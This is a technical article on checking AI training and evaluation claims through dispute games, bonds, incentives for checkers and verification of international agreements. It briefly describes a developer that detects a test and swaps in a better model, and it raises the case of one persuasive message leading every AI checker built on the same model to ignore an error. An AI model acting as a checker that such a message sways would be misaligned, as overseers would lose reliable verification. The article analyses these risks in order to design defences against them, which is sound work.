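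The protocol also requires every experiment to give the same result each time. This is a serious limitation when the experiment is a human expert grading an essay or a medical answer. Two honest experts may disagree, so the learner could discard all of an honest prover's answers because of one borderline case.

### Comparing models that rarely make mistakes

An allowance of one percentage point is useless for comparing two medical models that make one and two errors per million cases. Canetti and colleagues' main theorem therefore sets η to zero. For any ε > 0, the learner picks a model whose share of wrong answers is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, except with probability β. The learner needs on the order of

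(1 + 1/ε²) × log(1/β)

true answers, and it has to obtain only one of these itself if the provers can supply the rest. The amount of communication grows as a fixed power of d, the length of an input in bits. With a single prover, the learner would have to obtain the true answer for almost every possible input.

The protocol uses only inputs on which the two models disagree, because the others can't affect the comparison. If the models make yes-or-no predictions and B makes more than twice as many errors as A, then A is wrong on fewer than a third of the disagreements. About 54 randomly chosen disagreements are enough to identify A as the better model with 95 percent confidence, however rare the errors are.

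Finding a random disagreement among 2ᵈ possible inputs is harder. If all inputs are equally likely, the learner can pick a random position in an ordered list of the disagreements and ask the provers which input is there. It checks that input's position by having them count the disagreements before it, using a form of bisection. One prover states the total and the count for each half of the input space. If the total is false, at least one of the counts for the halves is too, and the other prover points to it. They repeat this on that half until a single input remains, which the learner checks directly. A space of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs takes 100 rounds.

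For other measures of error, such as the distance between a prediction and the true value, the guarantee weakens from a factor of 1 + ε to 3 + ε. The protocol then favours inputs where the two models' predictions are far apart, because a few large errors may determine which model is better.

To achieve this precision, the provers may have to examine every possible input. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with η = 0 can avoid this if the provers can only query the models. Giving everyone the models' full descriptions would not help either, because a protocol that avoided the exhaustive search could then efficiently solve 3-SAT, a logic problem that most researchers believe takes exponential time. A prompt of 100 characters has about 800 bits, so checking every prompt of that length is impossible. The work is manageable if each model depends on only a few known bits of the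 input.

They also prove that the learner must be able to choose its own experiment. If it receives only random examples with their true answers, it needs on the order of 1/η of them, because two models may differ on a single input that comes up with probability η. The dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the other model were right, so the learner cannot tell the provers apart until that input appears. A learner that can choose experiments but knows the distribution only from samples must also draw on the order of 1/η inputs.

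A protocol that allows both kinds of error is more practical for language models. Suppose the chosen model's error rate may be up to twice the better model's, plus one percentage point. For yes-or-no questions and 95 percent confidence, the learner can run both models on about 8,500 inputs and ask the provers for the true answers to 60 of those on which the models disagree. The simplest protocol would need about 60,000 true answers to keep the difference within one percentage point.

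Canetti and colleagues suggest that these protocols would often still work if both provers were self-interested but wanted opposite results. They do not prove this, but they cite the commercial use of refereed delegation in Verde as evidence. Delphi's documented settlement procedure adds little to that evidence, because only one party runs the model.

### Three questions about a score

A correctly computed score may still mislead if the developer deploys a different model or if the test measures the ability poorly. The schemes in this section differ in how they address these two problems and errors in computing the score.

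| Scheme | Was the score computed as stated? | Is this the deployed model? | Does the test measure what is claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a REE receipt | Yes, for the recorded inputs | No | No |
| Verde, as used in Judge | Yes, if one provider is honest | Only with checks on live answers | No |
| Refereed learning | Yes, within the stated error, if one prover is honest | Only if the live service treats test queries like any others | In part |

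A developer could connect a score to the deployed model by committing to a hash of the weights before the evaluation and using the same hash for answers to customers. A customer could then dispute a live answer through Verde. The dispute requires a second party with access to the weights, which the developer may refuse to give. The record would also have to include any hidden instructions and tools that the live service adds, because the same weights can behave differently with them.

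Refereed learning doesn't need the weights, so the learner can send its questions to the live service. But the developer may detect the test and answer with a better model or more computing time. To prevent this, the learner would have to make its questions look like ordinary traffic and send them from accounts that the developer can't connect to the test.

A reproducible test can still be invalid. Ortega, Decker and Boneville acknowledge in *Introducing REE* that a receipt does not show whether a benchmark was well designed. For example, if a model saw the questions during training, an exact rerun will reproduce its inflated score. Refereed learning can avoid this problem by drawing new inputs and comparing the answers with the truth, but somebody must still decide which inputs matter and how serious each kind of error is. For a test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon,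 that decision may be more controversial than the score.

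## A worked example with one training run and a million false claims

Tournaments between computation hashes limit the burden of many false claims, and Verde can narrow a dispute about training to one operator. Combining them could produce a game for large training runs that anyone could enter. No known published system does this. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Verde and TAO without a tournament among many claims, and Arun and colleagues mention a tournament only in a footnote. The following design is therefore an illustration, and its results are calculated rather than measured.

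### The combined design

Suppose a training run takes 90 days for a million steps, or about 7.8 seconds per step, and costs $100 million. The client has fixed every setting, and everyone uses software that produces the same bits on every machine. Each party saves 100 checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps. Its claim is the root of a Merkle tree over the hashes of these checkpoints, with a proof that the run began from the agreed weights. The referee merges identical claims and pairs the remaining ones in a knockout bracket.

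In each match, the referee goes down the two trees to the first checkpoint where they differ. Both sides rerun the 10,000 steps leading to it, then follow Verde's procedure to find the first disputed step and operator. The referee runs that operator and eliminates any claim that is wrong about it.

Each side reruns at most 10,101 steps per match, or about 1 percent of the run. Rerunning that many steps on the original hardware takes about 22 hours and costs about $1 million. The next table shows the honest side's total against a million false claims.

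| Format | Honest side's matches | Computing, in full runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout bracket | 20 | 0.2 | $20 million |
| Dave, no censorship | up to 141 | 1.4 | $142 million |
| Dave, a full week of censorship | up to 201 | 2.0 | $203 million |
| All at once, as in BoLD | 1,000,000 | 10,101 | $1 trillion |

The figures for Dave use the 47 and 67 rounds that Nehab and colleagues calculated, with three opponents in each round. Dave's extra matches hardly matter on a rollup, where a match costs about 0.05 ether, but in this example they cost more than the training run.

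### Logging every step

In the table, the honest side starts from scratch in every match. But there are only 100 intervals between checkpoints. If the honest side records the hash of every step while it reruns an interval, it can find any later disagreement in that interval by looking up the recorded hashes. One pass through the whole run gives a complete log, and a million hashes take only 32 megabytes. A party that repeats somebody else's run can make the log as it goes, so its only extra work is the hashing.

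Hashing has to be fast for this to work. In Gensyn's 1.6-billion-parameter run, hashing took about 6 seconds per step, which would add 69 days to the example. *Training Witnesses* reports that recording a fingerprint of every step slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent. However, its method fingerprints the weights by hashing a small projection of them, and different weights can in principle have the same projection. The attacks tested in the paper all left detectable traces, but a dispute game still needs hashes of the full state, because the referee treats two states with the same hash as identical.

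A tree over only 100 checkpoints is a sparse computation hash, so the referee would need a further tournament for each disputed interval, as in Cartesi's first protocol. If the claim is instead the root over a complete log of all million step hashes, a Sybil that backs the true claim cannot lie about the steps between checkpoints. Verde's step hash covers the record of every operator, so using it for each step would also determine the answers in Verde's second phase in advance. Every party would then need its complete log before the tournament starts.

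The log shows where two claims differ but does not contain the tensors that the referee needs. To supply them, the honest side has to rebuild the state just before the disputed step, which it can do by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes for audits of fine-tuning. With only 100 checkpoints, this could mean rerunning almost 10,000 steps, so the log alone would save little in the worst case. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, rebuilding the state takes at most 2.2 hours. For a model with 405 billion parameters, 1,000 checkpoints would fill about 4.9 petabytes if the weights and Adam's records all use 32 bits per number.

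| Format | Computing without a log, in full runs | Computing once the log exists, in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout bracket | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Dave, no censorship | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Dave, a full week of censorship | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| All at once | 10,101 | at most about 1 |

The last figure holds only if the referee collects all the disputed steps before anyone has to supply tensors. The honest side can then go through the run once more and save the tensors for each disputed operator as it reaches them, so answering a million false claims takes no more computing than one pass through every step. If the attacker could reveal its disputes a few at a time, the honest side might have to make many passes.

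An honest trainer who did not keep a log must repeat the full training run to make one. This saves compute overall only if the trainer expects more than about 110 matches. In a knockout bracket, it would use more compute than it saves, and the main reason to have the log is to stop Sybils from misplaying the true claim.

Some costs still grow with the number of matches. Suppose each step has 10,000 operators, the tensors for a disputed operator take up 50 megabytes after the parties have split it, and the referee needs one second to run it. A match then involves these amounts of work:

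| Item | One match | A million matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes from one side to find the step | 1.3 kilobytes | 1.3 gigabytes |
| One side's list of operator hashes | 320 kilobytes | 320 gigabytes |
| Tensors sent to the referee | 50 megabytes | 50 terabytes |
| Referee's computing | 1 second | 11.6 days |

In a bracket, the honest side plays only 20 matches, but the referee may have to handle a million, since each match normally eliminates one claim. A regulator could divide this work among a few dozen machines. Many matches would end early, because a Sybil that has made up its hashes has no tensors to send.

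### Clocks for a training dispute

On a rollup, a week is long enough for an honest party to compute its claim and post it, but in the example, a party that starts after the trainer has published a result needs 90 days to repeat the run. The referee must therefore keep entry open for at least 90 days, unless the second party trains at the same time as the first. Longer runs make this wait longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

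Checking can be faster than training. If the trainer hands over its 100 checkpoints, a checker with 100 clusters can rerun all the intervals in parallel in a day, using the same total compute. But if interval 74 is wrong, the checker knows only that the claim is false. To find the true final weights, it has to start from its own result for interval 74 and retrain the last 26 intervals one after another, which takes about another 23 days.

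The tournament also needs different deadlines. A side that has to rerun 10,000 steps needs about a day for its moves, whereas Dave allows one hour. But the referee may not need to allow a week for blocked messages. Nehab and Teixeira used an ordinary server as the referee in their test with 300 false claims, and a regulator could do the same. An attacker could not then crowd out honest messages by paying higher fees, and the regulator could accept messages by several routes and telephone a party that misses a deadline. The parties would have to trust the regulator to be fair. The regulator would also need to allow some time for breakdowns, since an honest party's cluster may fail during a match.

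Let D be the time in days that one side needs for its moves in a match, and C the total allowance for blocked messages. With the timing rules described earlier, a knockout bracket of a million false claims takes at most

20 × (C + 2D) + C + D

days. Dave with 21 demotions takes 67 rounds if the attacker uses the whole allowance, and each round lasts 2D + 2C/21 days. The results are as follows.

| Time for one side's moves | Allowance for blocked messages | Bracket | Dave |
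|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (a rollup) | 1 week | 149 days | 50 days |
| 1 day (no log) | 1 week | 188 days | 179 days |
| 1 day (no log) | 1 day | 62 days | 140 days |
| 3 hours (log and 1,000 checkpoints) | 1 week | 152 days | 61 days |
| 3 hours (log and 1,000 checkpoints) | 1 day | 26 days | 23 days |

Dave replaces a few long rounds with many short ones. This helps a great deal when a match takes two hours and the allowance is a week, but not when both are about a day. A referee could reduce Dave's 140 days by allowing fewer losses. With a limit of two demotions, Nehab and colleagues' fitted formula gives about 75 days, which is still longer than the bracket. Dave also assumes that the honest side can play three matches at once. Without a log, that could require three clusters of the original size.

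The choice of referee and the log therefore matter more than the choice of tournament. With a regulator's shorter allowance and a log, either format could settle a million false claims in less than a month. If the second party started training only after the first had finished, waiting for its claim would take more than three times as long as the tournament.

### What each kind of claim costs

The true claim takes 90 days and $100 million to produce, but an attacker can invent a false one without any GPUs. It can fill a Merkle tree with made-up hashes and, for each further claim, change one leaf and recompute the 20 hashes above it. A million false claims take about 20 million hashes, which a laptop can compute in less than a minute.

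Sybil resistance reduces the cost of answering the false claims but not the cost of producing the true one. In a knockout bracket without a log, an honest second party spends $100 million to repeat the run and at most $20 million to defeat a million opponents. It would have to spend the $100 million even if nobody attacked, and reproducible software raises that cost by slowing the run.

Made-up claims are also easy to defeat. An attacker who has not trained the model doesn't know the true hashes, so its claims are wrong from the first step. With a log, the honest side can refute them all by rerunning that one step from the agreed initial weights, which takes eight seconds. To place an error at step 734,562, the attacker needs the true hashes of all the steps before it. It could get them by training that far, or by copying them if honest parties post their hashes during the run. It can then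 place as many errors as it likes along the way. The costs calculated above therefore apply to an attacker who has trained the model or copied the hashes, such as a developer who trained a model honestly and altered it near the end.

Honest repetitions have been getting more expensive. Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's data, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At $1 billion per run, one match without a log would cost about $10 million.

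Repeating the final training run still costs less than developing the model. In Epoch's breakdown for models such as GPT-4, research staff account for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost, which also includes computing for experiments. Somebody who repeats the final run from a complete specification doesn't need the experiments or most of the staff.

Other verification methods have the same overhead. *SciCheck* (2026) compares a submitted training run with a reference run that the verifier carries out. For models with 300,000 parameters, verification took 1.7 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining, because the reference run is a full training run. Random spot checks avoid this overhead but can miss a change to a few steps.

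### What bonds can pay for

Nehab and colleagues consider Dave secure even without bonds, because the honest side's expenses grow only with the logarithm of the number of Sybils. The number of matches grows just as slowly in the training example, but each match costs about $1 million without a log. If entry were free, an attacker with the true hashes could spend almost nothing and make the honest side spend $20 million in a bracket without a log, or $142 million in Dave.

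A bond of $1 million per claim would correct this, because the bond from each defeated claim would cover one match. With 100 false claims, the attacker would lose $100 million in bonds, while the honest side would play seven matches for about $7 million. A million false claims would require $1 trillion in bonds, which makes an attack of that size unrealistic. Large bonds on rollups shut out people who could easily afford the computing, but a $1 million bond here would exclude hardly anyone who can pay $100 million to repeat the run.

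The referee could also require a bond from the original trainer to deter it from cheating. Its size depends on how likely the trainer is to lose it. *OVIG* works out the necessary penalty for a provider whose work a committee checks at random. If the provider receives no fee and the checks never convict an honest provider, the penalty must exceed

(s + (1 − p) × g) / p,

where s is the training cost that the provider saves by cheating, g is its private gain if the cheating succeeds, and p is the chance that the check exposes it. In a dispute game, p is the chance that an honest party has repeated the run and disputes the result. Suppose that cheating saves $100 million and brings a gain of $1 billion.

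| Chance of an honest repetition | Bond needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 99% | $111 million |
| 90% | $222 million |
| 50% | $1.2 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion |

If a repetition is unlikely, few developers could post a large enough bond. The referee would also have to guess the private gain, which perhaps only the developer knows. The formula assumes that the developer weighs only money, so it gives little guidance about a developer with other reasons to cheat.

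A confiscated bond of $111 million would cover the $100 million cost of repeating the training run, but the second party can collect it only if the trainer cheated. If the trainer was honest, the second party has spent $100 million to confirm a true claim. Lerner and Futoransky use the bonds won in each round to pay for the next, which could finance a long series of matches, but the second party has to repeat the training run before the first match.

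## Who supplies the one honest party

Every guarantee so far assumes that somebody honest will repeat the work and respond in time if the result is false. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, call this assumption unrealistic for a large public network because they doubt that anyone would donate computing power without a reason. Their system, TrueBit, adds payments for checkers to a bisection game.

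### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) described the problem for Ethereum, whose rules then required miners to check one another's transactions for free. A miner who spent a long time checking fell behind in the race to add the next block, so a rational miner might accept blocks without checking them. Luu and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame it for a failure that temporarily disrupted the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

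The same cycle appears wherever checking is expensive. If somebody always checks, cheating is unprofitable, so nobody cheats. The checkers then find nothing, so they stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again.

A reward for catching cheats does not guarantee that anyone will check honestly. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), a paper on machine-learning training, shows that checking loses money under any fixed reward if cheating is rare enough. If the reward is $250 million and cheating occurs in 1 percent of runs, a check that costs $100 million earns $2.5 million on average. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds that a validator with little or no deposit at risk would rather challenge at random than pay for the computation.

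### A game between a trainer and a checker

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyzes a game between one party that makes a claim and another that may check it, and works out how often the first cheats and the second fails to check. To apply the game to the training example, suppose that checking costs $100 million and that a trainer caught cheating pays its $250 million bond to the checker. If cheating succeeds, the trainer gains $1 billion and the checker loses a $150 million deposit.

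| | Trainer cheats | Trainer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Checker repeats the run | checker +150, trainer −250 | checker −100, trainer 0 |
| Checker does nothing | checker −150, trainer +1,000 | both 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If the trainer cheats with probability p, the checker earns 250p − 100 on average by checking and −150p by doing nothing. These are equal at p = 25 percent. If the checker checks with probability q, the trainer earns 1,000(1 − q) − 250q on average by cheating, which is zero at q = 80 percent. Cheating therefore succeeds in 5 percent of runs (25 percent × 20 percent).

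In general, with checking cost C, trainer's bond R, checker's loss L and trainer's gain U,

p = C / (R + L) and q = U / (R + U).

Raising the trainer's bond to $1 billion helps less than one might expect. The trainer then cheats in only 8.7 percent of runs, but the checker checks only half of all runs, so cheating still succeeds in 4.3 percent. Raising the checker's deposit from $150 million to $250 million instead works slightly better, cutting successful cheating to 4 percent of runs for a much smaller sum. But the checker already loses an average of $37.5 million per run in the original example, so nobody would take the job without a fee.

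The cost of checking matters most, because the chance of successful cheating is proportional to it. For a rollup, Mamageishvili and Felten assume that a check costs $1, the bond is $1 million, the checker's deposit is $100,000 and a successful thief takes $1 billion. Cheating then succeeds about once in a billion claims, or once in more than 100,000 years at one claim an hour. The dilemma is almost harmless on a rollup, but it is serious for a large training run because checking one costs far more.

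Mamageishvili and Felten also find that adding checkers makes the problem worse. Checkers who catch a false claim share the reward, so when there are more of them, each expects a smaller reward and checks less often. The next table applies their formulas to the training example, assuming that a checker who does nothing loses its deposit only if nobody else catches the cheat.

| Checkers | Each one checks | Somebody checks | Trainer cheats | Cheating succeeds |
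|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 5 | 28% | 80% | 54% | 11% |

They would still want more than one checker, since some may be offline. They also expect real systems to do better than the model predicts, because public spirit or concern for their reputation leads some people to check.

Outsiders without a deposit add little. In the game with one official checker, an outsider who repeats the run wins something only if the trainer has cheated and the official checker has done nothing, which happens 5 percent of the time. Even if the outsider then collected both deposits, $400 million in total, the average prize would be $20 million for a check that costs $100 million. Opening a dispute game to everyone therefore doesn't guarantee that any outsider will check the run.

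### Planting errors on purpose

If checkers stop looking because they never find errors, the system can plant some. TrueBit requires providers to submit a wrong answer in about one task in a thousand and pays a jackpot to checkers who notice.

The provider prepares a right and a wrong answer and posts a hash of each. A random draw, which only the provider can read at this stage, decides which answer it must present. Verifiers must commit to any objection before the provider reveals the draw. If the error was planted, the objectors share the jackpot, and the client still receives the right answer.

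Since only one task in a thousand pays, the jackpot must be at least a thousand times the cost of a check. That is $100 for an evaluation question that costs ten cents to rerun. For the training run, the jackpot is $100 billion, and with ten such runs a year, a planted error would turn up about once a century. A client could plant errors more often. The checker in the example always checks if more than 25 percent of claims are false, according to Mamageishvili and Felten's formula. At that rate, paying the $250 million reward for each planted error would cost the client about $62.5 million per run on average. Planted errors therefore suit evaluations, which have thousands of short tasks, much better than training.

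The method is expensive even for small tasks. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients would have to pay a tax of 500 to 5,000 percent of a task's cost to fund the jackpots and keep the system running.

A verifier could also use Sybils, objecting under many names to collect a larger share of the jackpot, so TrueBit halves the total with each additional objection. Ten objections reduce it to 1/512 of its original size. This makes extra names unprofitable, but an attacker can still use them to drive out honest verifiers. After finding a planted error, it can object a hundred times, leaving almost nothing for anyone else, and submit a false result of its own once the honest verifiers have given up.

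Teutsch and Reitwießner answer that verifiers should ignore such episodes and keep picking tasks at random. With an average of five honest verifiers per task, the chance that at least one checks any given task is above 99 percent. Their calculation assumes that the attacker holds no more than a sixth of the verifiers' deposits. It also assumes that honest verifiers stay after somebody has wiped out a jackpot, although the rest of the design assumes that they work only for profit.

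Another weakness is that a provider can announce that its answer contains no planted error, and verifiers who believe it then have no reason to check. Teutsch and Reitwießner later added a penalty for revealing the draw early, under which half of the provider's deposit goes to whoever reports it. For high-stakes tasks, they expect people with their own interest in the outcome to check without a jackpot, as a rival developer might.

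### Paying for evidence of a check

A client can also pay checkers whether or not they find an error, as it does when it hires two trainers for the same run. The client then needs evidence that they did the work, since anyone can report "no error found" without checking.

Mamageishvili and Felten design a test of whether checkers know the result. The claimant first posts only a sealed commitment to its result, along with a random challenge. Each checker hashes the challenge, its own private key and the result together. It must post a short message if the hash falls below a set threshold, and stay silent otherwise, so it can't tell whether to post without knowing the result. A checker that posts correctly receives a payment, and one that gets it wrong loses its deposit.

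Let P be the chance that a checker has to post, m the payment, c the cost of posting and L the deposit. Checking pays if

P × (m − c + L) > C.

A large deposit satisfies this condition even if P is small. But people will join only if the average payment, P × (m − c), covers both the cost of checking and the return they could have earned on the deposit elsewhere. For the training run, the client could pay $1 billion with a probability of a little over 10 percent, or about $100 million on average. With the test, every checker checks every time, which no bounty achieved in the game above, but the client pays the full cost of each check.

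Penalties alone can keep validators checking claims when checking costs little. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes that a rollup occasionally pick one validator at random and demand the two hashes just below the root of the new state's Merkle tree. A validator that fails to answer in time pays a penalty. Validators stay attentive if checking a claim costs no more than the chance of a test times the penalty, divided by the number of validators. Lee puts the cost at 13.9 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten validators and a penalty of $498, the rollup must run a test in only 0.28 percent of periods, so each validator faces one about every 25 days. A hundred validators would require ten times as many tests.

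For the training run, the penalty would have to be at least $100 million even if the client tested every checker every time.

Both tests show that a checker knows the result, but not how the checker learned it. As in the game of coding, a checker with many names can do the work once and collect a payment under each name. A dishonest trainer can also pass its false result to accomplices, who collect payments for confirming it. An honest checker would still get a different result and could dispute the claim, so the tests work as long as at least one paid checker is independent of the trainer.

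### How a cheat can buy back its bond

Even a checker who finds a false claim might not collect the reward. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, studies rollups that pay a share of the proposer's deposit to the first challenger who wins. The proposer can influence which challenge ends first. If it controls a validator, it can challenge itself, lose that game before the honest challenger's game ends, and take the reward. It then loses only the share of the deposit that the system keeps.

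A proposer without a validator of its own can auction the right to win first. Suppose its deposit is $250 million, of which the winner receives 90 percent. Validators who value the prize at almost the same amount will bid almost all of it. In Lee's model, n bidders have valuations spread evenly over a narrow range of width w, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The proposer's average loss is

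(share kept by the system × deposit) + 2w / (n + 1).

With nine bidders and a range of $5 million, this comes to $26 million instead of $250 million. The winner gains only $0.5 million on average, before fees. Adding bidders or raising the reward reduces the proposer's loss further.

Lee may overstate how readily validators would join, because the condition for joining is based only on the winner's gain. Before the auction, each of the nine has a one-in-nine chance of winning, so it can expect only about $56,000. A false claim still loses the dispute, but deterrence is weaker because the cheat risks little and the next checker has less reason to spend $100 million.

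Lee proposes two defences. The first is to hold the reward until all challenges have ended and then pay it by a fixed rule, for example to whoever challenged first. Someone watching for incoming challenges could still copy one and submit the copy first. The second is to have validators post hashes of their decisions and reveal the decisions later, so nobody can react to a challenge while it is secret. This needs more transactions, and posting a hash may itself reveal the challenge.

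A system can also keep most of a confiscated bond, as Arbitrum does by paying out only 1 percent. This limits how much the cheat can recover but leaves little reward for the checker. In the training game, a 1 percent reward would raise the rate of cheating from 25 to 66 percent. The rule suits Arbitrum better because checking costs so little there.

### Bribes that keep honest moves out

An honest party that has done the work must still get its moves to the referee. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* points out that the two sides have unequal incentives. A successful attacker may take everything on the rollup, and so should be willing to spend nearly that much, while a successful defender gains none of it.

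In *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, Berger, Felten and colleagues treat the contest as an auction held once per block. The defender offers the block's builder a fee to include the defender's next move. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out. The winner pays, and the builder cares only about the current block.

Suppose the defender needs to get two moves into ten blocks and has $10. It offers $5 each time. The attacker has to win nine of the ten blocks, which costs $45. In general, a defender with budget D who needs N moves in T blocks should offer D/N each time, and the attacker can win only with a budget of at least

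D × (T − N + 1) / N.

The attacker needs about 832 times the defender's budget when 60 moves must fit in a week (50,000 blocks). Berger and colleagues calculate the budget the defender would need against an attacker with $10 billion, roughly what Arbitrum held at the time.

| Who decides what goes into a block | Defender's budget |
|---|---|
| One builder, who takes the higher offer | $12 million |
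| The same, but 2 percent of builders use the default software | $5.6 million |
| About 20 builders, any of whom can include the move | less than $1 million |

They suggest defending by making the same offer every time, which is the best strategy in the first case and close to the best in the second. The last row describes a design with several builders per block. Ethereum's developers were considering a version of this design in early 2025. Under it, the attacker has to pay all 20 builders to leave a move out, while the defender needs only one to include it. Their model omits both Ethereum's base fee, which rises when blocks are full, and attackers who open several disputes at once.

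These budgets come on top of the bonds, and the honest party must have the money ready.

If a regulator referees the game on its own server, there are no block builders to bribe, but the trainer could bribe the checker instead. In the training game, a checker who has found a false result gains $250 million by reporting it and loses $150 million if the cheating succeeds, so any bribe above $400 million would buy its silence. The trainer could afford that, since it stands to gain $1 billion. If ten checkers had all found the error, the trainer would have to offer each of them as much, because any one of them could claim the whole reward by being the only one to report. That would total $4 billion, more than the trainer would gain by cheating. With more checkers, each may check less often, but bribing them all is harder, provided that they are separate parties.

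### Verifiers that fail together

Suppose each verifier has a 30 percent chance of being sound, meaning it repeats the work correctly and reports what it finds. If the verifiers are independent, the chance that ten include at least one sound verifier is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance of a fault that disables all of them at once.

| Verifiers | At least one is sound, independent failures | With a 20% shared fault |
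|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 79.9% |

With a shared fault of 20 percent, adding verifiers cannot raise the last column above 80 percent. Halving the fault to 10 percent would raise the figure for ten verifiers to 87 percent.

Arun and colleagues warn that Verde needs trainers who are unlikely to suffer related faults, as trainers who use the same outside data centre might. An intruder there could alter every run in the same way, so the hashes would match and no dispute would begin. Shared software carries a similar risk, and bitwise reproducibility encourages everyone to use the same library. Separately written programs that follow the same order of operations would reduce this risk without making honest results differ.

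The verifier's dilemma is also a fault that verifiers share. Those with similar costs and rewards tend to find checking unprofitable at the same time, so a fall in the reward can make all of them stop.

If AI agents do the checking, ten copies of one model are not ten independent verifiers, because they have the same weights and are likely to miss the same things. This matters little when they rerun a fixed computation, which gives the same result whoever starts it. It matters more if agents also have to judge whether a specification is complete, whether a log looks suspicious or whether a mismatch is worth disputing. A developer who finds a message that persuades one copy to ignore an error can send it to all ten.

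Different models may also share weaknesses, particularly if their training data is similar. Planting errors is one way to measure this. If two verifiers each miss 30 percent of planted errors and fail independently, 9 percent of the errors should get past both. If 25 percent get past both, adding the second verifier has reduced the share of undetected errors only from 30 to 25 percent.

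## Verifying AI agreements between rival developers or states

Rival developers or states have little reason to collude, and each would like to catch the other cheating. They could therefore supply the honest party that a dispute game needs, even without a reward. But to repeat a training run, a rival needs the data, the code and the starting weights, which the other side wants to keep from it.

### Re-running declared work

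*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four things for inspectors to check: that declared computations happened as described, that evaluation results are correct, that known data centres ran no undeclared computations, and that no hidden data centres exist. It proposes six layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own.

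Re-running mainly supports the sensor layer. The host (the side whose data centres are under inspection) saves checkpoints during training. Inspectors pick neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeat the training between them on a "trusted cluster", which the inspecting side supplies and operates. The host guards the room, blocks radio signals and checks people as they leave. Power readings from the host's data centre help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done there.

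*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that each data centre keep a register of its work. Inspectors would rerun parts of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. They would also count the chips in each inspected data centre and install cameras to check that none are added or removed. Once they had confirmed enough of the register, the unconfirmed chip-hours would be too few for a forbidden training run.

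Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and expect that the code it receives could become as secret as the location of nuclear weapons. They also describe a method that needs no access to code, in which inspectors divide the chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to the outside. A pod can serve a model's text answers but can't exchange gradients with other pods fast enough to join a large training run.

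*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design that doesn't need machines that both sides trust. Network taps hash the traffic entering and leaving the host's servers and send the inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors later pick some of these at random, and the host feeds the matching data into three small clusters inside its own data centre. The host trusts one cluster, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster re-runs the work, and a verdict is released only if all three agree.

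Nobody has built this system, but engineers have tried some of the parts. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports bench tests of one part, the hashing of network traffic. Baker and colleagues mention an evaluation pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined, using chips that hide each party's data from the other.

### Where a dispute game would fit

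In Cankaya's design, a disagreement among the clusters triggers an investigation, but he doesn't specify its rules. Until the investigation ends, any one cluster can block a verdict, much as a single Sybil can in the game of coding. A dispute game like Verde could show which cluster was wrong.

Rival states may not trust each other's chips to referee a dispute. Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A referee that runs one operator can be much simpler than a cluster that replays a whole model. If the game narrows the dispute to a single multiplication or addition, as in Agatha, the delegates could check it by hand.

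The game could also help separate accidents from cheating. Cankaya points out that a mismatch may come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but a host that can blame every mismatch on a fault has less reason to fear being caught. Verde's records show whether the disputed operator had the wrong settings, a wrong input or a wrong output. A single wrong bit in one output could well be an accident, but replaced training data would be hard to explain as one.

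Even so, the referee would rule against an honest host whose run contained one flipped bit, because every later state would differ from the correct one. The parties would need a rule for such cases, such as accepting the state after a tiny fault as a new starting point and checking the rest of the run from there.

The clusters also need to produce bit-identical results even though they contain different chips. Verde does this by making every chip add in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) instead lets the host use its normal software and emulates the host's GPU, including each rounding, on an ordinary processor. For one type of block in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the emulator matched four types of NVIDIA GPU exactly. It also matched all 71 million values compared in an attention block.

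The host has to record only its hardware, software versions, weights, division of work and batch sizes. This works for inference on NVIDIA chips if the software avoids performing additions in an unpredictable order. Cankaya did not test training, whose backward pass uses such additions more often, although deterministic replacements exist.

### Checking a run without learning its secrets

In a dispute game, the referee sees only the disputed operator, but a rival that repeats the run still gets the weights. To keep them secret, the rival's copy would have to stay inside a sealed cluster.

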